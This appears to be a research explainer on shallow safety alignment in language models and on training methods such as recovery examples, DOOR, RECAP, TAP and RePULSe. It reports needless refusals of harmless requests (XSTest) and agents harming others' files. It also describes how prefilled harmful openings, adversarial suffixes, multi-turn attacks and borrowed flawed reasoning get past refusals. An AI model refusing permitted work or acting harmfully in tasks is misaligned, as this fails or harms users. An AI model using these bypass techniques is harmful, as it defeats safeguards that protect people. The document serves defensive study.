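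The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability of a harmful continuation after it. Suppose these are 0.0001 and 0.9. If a developer draws 16 responses to each of 1,000 harmful requests, only one or two of the 16,000 will open with compliance. Training has made harmful answers rare by making compliant openings rare, and the samples contain almost no data about how the model continues after such an opening. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model never starts a harmful answer but would always finish one that had already been started.

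### Refusals a few tokens deep

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions. Opening with a refusal phrase greatly reduces harmful answers even in a model without safety training. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version of Llama-2-7B to begin with one, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

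They also had another model write harmful answers to the same instructions, and compared the base and safety-trained models' next-token probabilities at each position in those answers. The KL divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mainly changed how answers begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when it started from scratch. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer to continue, it produced a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, and with the first 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

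A fine-tuning experiment supports the same interpretation. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the loss kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

Sampling may not be the only cause. People who write demonstrations don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so supervised data has the same gap. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once the opening determines the rest of a response, the gradient at later positions is small whatever the training objective. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes the related argument that in supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, early tokens receive the strongest updates because they affect every later prediction. If these accounts are right, adding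 complete harmful answers as rejected responses won't be enough to change what the model does halfway through one.

Llama 2 is an old model, but *ShallowDefend* (2026), from October, still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

### Teaching the model to stop partway

Qi and colleagues tried to fix the problem by putting the model in the situation it never reaches by itself. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately, and the other half, they started the response with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the original model's own answers to preserve its other behavior. The recovery examples switch abruptly to a refusal in the middle of a harmful instruction,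 so a labeler or a model would be unlikely to write one.

After this training, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 42.1%, and supplying 40 tokens succeeded 4.5% of the time instead of 57.0%. The win rate on an older version of AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The most relevant test for rare failures supplies no opening and only varies the sampling settings, such as temperature, until the model gives a harmful answer. Its success rate on the same 330 instructions fell from 54.9% to 11.3%, so the training also helped when the model produced a bad start on its own.

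Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, added a penalty on the harmful text itself. Their method, DOOR, combines the recovery loss with a term that resembles the rejected half of DPO:

−(2/β) × ln σ( −β ln[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

DOOR's penalty on the harmful response y⁻ shrinks as that response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model, and the penalty's gradient shrinks too. DOOR differs from DPO mainly in keeping this penalty separate from the term that raises the refusal's probability. Suppose β = 0.5 and the harmful response has a log-ratio of −10, while the refusal is no more probable than at the start. DPO's margin is already 5, so the pair's gradient has about one seventy-fifth of its initial weight, and further training on the pair will do little to make the refusal more probable. In DOOR, the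 push toward the refusal doesn't depend on how far the harmful response's probability has fallen.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues got harmful responses by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a small set of harmful examples and having the copy write more. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the last is the rate of needless refusal on XSTest.

| Training | Opening words supplied | Adversarial suffix | Attack over several turns | Needless refusal |
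|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| DOOR with weighted tokens | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Most of the protection against supplied openings comes from the recovery examples, and the penalty adds a little. The method in the last row gives extra weight to tokens such as "cannot" that turn an answer toward refusal. It did best against attacks but refused harmless requests more often. None of the methods protected much against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues attribute to the lack of such conversations in the training data.

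The DPO training data included complete harmful answers, but training mainly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens. It also made the model less likely than the original to refuse after a harmful opening. These results fit the gradient accounts better than an explanation based on sampling alone. Training on recovery examples changed the model more evenly across the response, apparently because it put the training signal at the later positions.

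### Another model's beginning and the policy's own ending

In recovery training, the developer writes both the bad opening and the refusal that follows it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) supply only the opening in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They worked with reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and first showed that these models readily follow reasoning they are given. A 32-billion-parameter model answered 72.2% of StrongReject's harmful requests safely, but its safe-response rate fell to 35.1% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The smaller model's rate rose from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from the larger model's reasoning.

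Their method, RECAP, makes use of this weakness during reinforcement learning:

1. For harmful requests, a model with weak safety training writes unsafe reasoning. For harmless requests that sound dangerous, a copy of that model that has learned to refuse too much writes overcautious reasoning.
2. On half of the safety prompts, the trainer places up to 500 words of this flawed reasoning at the start of the policy's response. On the other half, the policy starts from nothing.
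3. The policy writes 16 continuations, each with further reasoning and a final answer. The reward depends on the final answer.
4. A variant of GRPO called DAPO makes the better continuations more probable and the worse ones less so. The update skips the borrowed words, and the trainer drops any prompt whose continuations all fail or all do well.

The method is therefore partly off-policy and partly on-policy. The borrowed words set the situation the policy faces, but the policy wrote every token that the update reinforces or discourages. Training penalizes the policy's own way of going along with bad reasoning and rewards its own way of breaking away from it. RECAP's training set has 1,000 harmful requests, so one pass produces about 8,000 continuations of unsafe reasoning. At the rate of one bad start in 10,000, ordinary sampling would have produced one or two.

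The table compares RECAP with DAPO on the same prompts without any borrowed reasoning. All figures are percentages, and higher is better. The last column is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered helpfully.

| Model and training | StrongReject | StrongReject with flawed reasoning supplied | WildJailbreak | Fortress | Helpfulness, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, none | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 60.8 | 90.4 |
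| Llama 8B, DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 91.9 |
| Qwen 14B, none | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 57.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 14B, DAPO | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 67.9 | 96.8 |
| Qwen 14B, RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 80.2 | 96.8 |

Peng and colleagues report average relative gains over DAPO of 12.3% (about 10 percentage points) on direct harmful requests, 21.0% (about 15 points) on jailbreaks and 7.8% (about 6 points) on helpfulness. Nearly all of the gain on direct harmful requests comes from the test that supplies flawed reasoning. On harmful requests without supplied reasoning, RECAP added 2.9 points for one model and nothing for the other, because DAPO had already brought both close to 100%. The jailbreak results are better evidence, since those tests supply no reasoning and the policy has to recover from its own flawed reasoning. RECAP's accuracy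 on mathematics was at least as high as DAPO's.

Varying the share of safety prompts with borrowed reasoning showed that the model needs training both with and without it. Every share from 25% to 100% gave safer models than DAPO, but 100% did worse than intermediate shares because the model never practiced starting safely by itself. Safe borrowed reasoning was worse than none, because the model could earn the reward by following it and so learned nothing about correcting an error.

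The exact wording of the flawed reasoning seems to matter little, since a Qwen3 model did almost equally well whether a Qwen or a Llama model had written it. When the trained model corrected itself, the first correction came after the first quarter of its own reasoning in 68.9% of cases, so it had not just learned to spot where the borrowed text ended. When an attacker replaced all of the reasoning, 98.1% of the Llama model's answers were still safe after this training, compared with 70.3% after DAPO.

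These tests are too small to show what happens to a rare failure, and the policy's own rare failures may differ from another model's ordinary bad reasoning.

### Harm that the average hides

Sometimes the policy produces the failure during training, but training still makes it more common. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found this with agents that use software tools to carry out harmless requests. In its tasks, acting at once usually works, but in a few episodes a hidden condition makes the same action harmful. For example, the action might delete someone else's file. The agent can find out by checking first, but each check slightly reduces its reward, and acting at once earns more on average.

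Their method, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), changes how much each response in a GRPO group counts. Both methods first standardize the rewards, so that each response has a score z equal to its distance from the group's average in standard deviations. GRPO uses z directly as the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. With a group of G responses, TAP computes

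w = e^(−2z) / (sum of e^(−2z) over the group), and advantage = 1 − G × w

The weight w grows exponentially as the reward falls. Dong and colleagues used groups of 32 responses, but eight are enough to show the effect. Suppose six act immediately and succeed, one checks first, and one acts immediately and does harm.

| Response | Number | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP weight | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
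| Acts at once, succeeds | 6 | 1.0 | +0.46 | 0.2% each | +0.98 |
| Checks first | 1 | 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.7% | +0.94 |
| Acts at once, does harm | 1 | −1.0 | −2.59 | 97.9% | −6.84 |

The condition is hidden from the agent, so all seven responses that act immediately reflect the same decision. Under GRPO, their advantages add up to +0.15, so training pushes the agent slightly away from checking. Under TAP, they add up to −0.94, so training pushes it toward checking. Penalizing harm more heavily under GRPO would not have the same effect as TAP, because standardizing the rewards keeps the advantage of a single bad response in a group of eight above −2.65, however low its reward.

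Preference pairs could also fail to teach the model to make the check. If a developer paired the best response in this group with the worst, the model would act immediately in both, and neither would include the check.

An episode is risky if the hidden condition is present. The next table gives the percentage of risky episodes in which the agent did harm. Dong and colleagues adapted CAPE-Bench, an existing benchmark, and built SafeTask themselves.

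| Model | CAPE-Bench: before | GRPO | TAP | SafeTask: before | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 99.7 | 66.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 34.4 | 86.1 | 27.9 | 84.8 | 99.3 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 | 98.6 | 25.4 | 78.9 | 99.0 | 56.9 |

GRPO made every agent more harmful. After TAP, Qwen asked for permission in almost every episode on CAPE-Bench and still completed 94.9% of the safe tasks, compared with 85.9% after GRPO. The results on SafeTask are much weaker. All three agents still did harm in most risky episodes, and Olmo improved by only about three points.

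The zero for Qwen covers about 256 risky episodes built from four task templates. Dong and colleagues had kept only templates on which the untrained model already took the careful path at least 5% of the time, so training had careful behavior to reinforce. Because they controlled the simulation, they could also set how often risky episodes appeared. They assumed that 10% of episodes would be risky in real use, but made 40% risky during CAPE-Bench training, then gave each risky episode a weight of 0.25 and each safe one a weight of 1.5 to correct for the difference.

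This oversampling probably matters a great deal, because TAP can penalize checking more than GRPO does when no response in a group causes harm. If seven responses act immediately and succeed while one checks first, the one that checks has the lowest reward. GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65, and TAP gives it −6.87. When 40% of episodes are risky, a group of 32 almost always includes some risky ones. SafeTask kept its natural rates during training, so on a task where 6% of episodes are risky, about one group in seven would include none. That may partly explain the weaker results, along with an instruction in most SafeTask prompts to use as few tool calls as possible.

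Reweighting can therefore correct a failure that appears regularly in samples. If a failure occurs once in a million responses, the group would contain no examples of it to reweight. A developer who doesn't know what triggers the failure also can't make it more frequent in a simulation.

### Choosing where rare failures come from

A developer who wants to use rare failures as rejected responses has to make them more common. Sources of these responses differ in how closely the text resembles the model's real failures, how much it costs, and whether the rejected response can be identified by something other than its harm.

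| Source | Realism | Cost | Risk of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers to adversarial or reworded prompts | Its own text, though the prompts may be unusual | A search for prompts, then a few samples of each | Small within a pair, but the model may learn to refuse odd-looking prompts |
| A less restricted model | Depends on how similar the two models are | Low | High if it writes every rejected response |
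| The model under a harmful instruction or with altered activations | Often poor | Low | High if the failures are exaggerated |
| A copy fine-tuned to fail | Better if real failures are available to train on | High if those are hard to find | High if the copy writes every rejected response |
| A flawed opening that the model continues | Borrowed beginning, own continuation | One more model to run | Small if the same model writes both continuations |

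Rewording a prompt can make a one-in-a-million failure common without changing the model, as Angell and colleagues found with ordinary paraphrases. A few samples may then include both a refusal and a harmful answer, which form a self-generated pair with a clear contrast. However, the pair is self-generated only for the reworded prompt. The policy would almost never give the harmful answer to the original prompt, so if the developer attaches it there, training pushes down text that is already improbable, which causes the squeezing effect.

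In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) tried to make an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B safer. As a baseline, they ran DPO, always using that model's answer as the rejected one and an answer from Meta's safety-trained version as the chosen one. On AdvBench, this reduced attack success from 91.2% to 82.2% after 100 steps and to 56.2% after 800. Reinforcement learning on the model's own drafts and revisions reduced it to 34.5% in 100 steps, with fewer needless refusals. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the answers came from, because the reinforcement learning also used a rubric of 167 questions and the tests scored only the revised answer. However, knowing which model wrote an answer was enough to predict its label in every DPO pair, and this arrangement worked worst in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments.

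Instructed and altered models produce failures easily, but Xun and colleagues showed that these often don't resemble real ones. Letting such a model write only the beginning of a response partly solves this. RECAP uses this approach with reinforcement learning, but it could also supply preference pairs. The policy would continue one flawed opening several times, and the judge would pick a continuation that recovers and one that doesn't. The two responses would share an opening, the policy would have written both continuations, and the main difference would be whether the model corrected itself. The developer would have to exclude the shared opening from any supervised term in the loss, or the model would learn to write it.

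### From common failures to rare ones

Suppressing common failures could also suppress rare ones that share a cause, which would make all this effort unnecessary. Suppose one failure has a probability of 1%, another has a probability of one in a million, and both depend on the same internal feature. A change that lowers their scores by 3 relative to everything else cuts each probability to about a twentieth, so the rare failure falls to about one in 20 million without appearing in a sample. If the two share nothing, removing the common failure frees 1% of the probability for other responses. If that 1% is spread among them in proportion to their existing probabilities, the rare failure would become about 1% more likely.

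Some experiments show helpful transfer. In RECAP, training on borrowed reasoning made models safer against jailbreaks that contained no borrowed reasoning, and Zhang and Liu saw a similar effect in image models. But neither result involved outputs anywhere near as rare as one in a million.

There are also reasons for doubt. If a model has learned to refuse mainly through its first few words, its remaining failures are the ones where it doesn't open with a refusal, and safety training has changed the text after that opening least. The rate of common failures also doesn't reliably predict the rate of rare ones. Angell and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they drew relatively few samples, but to more requests once they drew over 1,000 from each.

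None of the studies of self-generated preference pairs measured the probability of a rare failure before and after training. Importance sampling can estimate this probability, though imprecisely. A direct test would train one copy of a model on self-generated pairs and another on pairs that include deliberately produced failures, then estimate the probability of the same rare failures in both copies and the original model.

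The closest measurement comes from reinforcement learning without pairs. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model to complete a single prompt, "This man is a", with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of any completion containing a word from a list of mostly swear words, instead of estimating it from samples. PPO and a simpler method reduced that probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. As bad completions became less likely, the policy sampled fewer of them, so training had fewer to penalize.

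The RePULSe method trains a second model alongside the policy to produce low-reward outputs that are still fairly probable under the policy. Each update raises the policy's average reward as usual and also lowers the probability of these outputs. The second model has to keep changing because the policy's remaining failures change. With the same total number of samples, and therefore half as many updates, RePULSe kept reducing the probability of bad completions throughout training and brought it much lower, at almost the same average reward.

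This is direct evidence that training on a policy's own samples can stall before it removes a rare failure, and that searching for the failure can help. But the evidence covers only one prompt and a small, old model, and two-token outputs are too short to include a harmful answer that begins well. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues also report a better balance between reward and bad outputs in further experiments. The second model can search only for outputs that the reward model scores poorly, so harmful outputs with good scores would remain.
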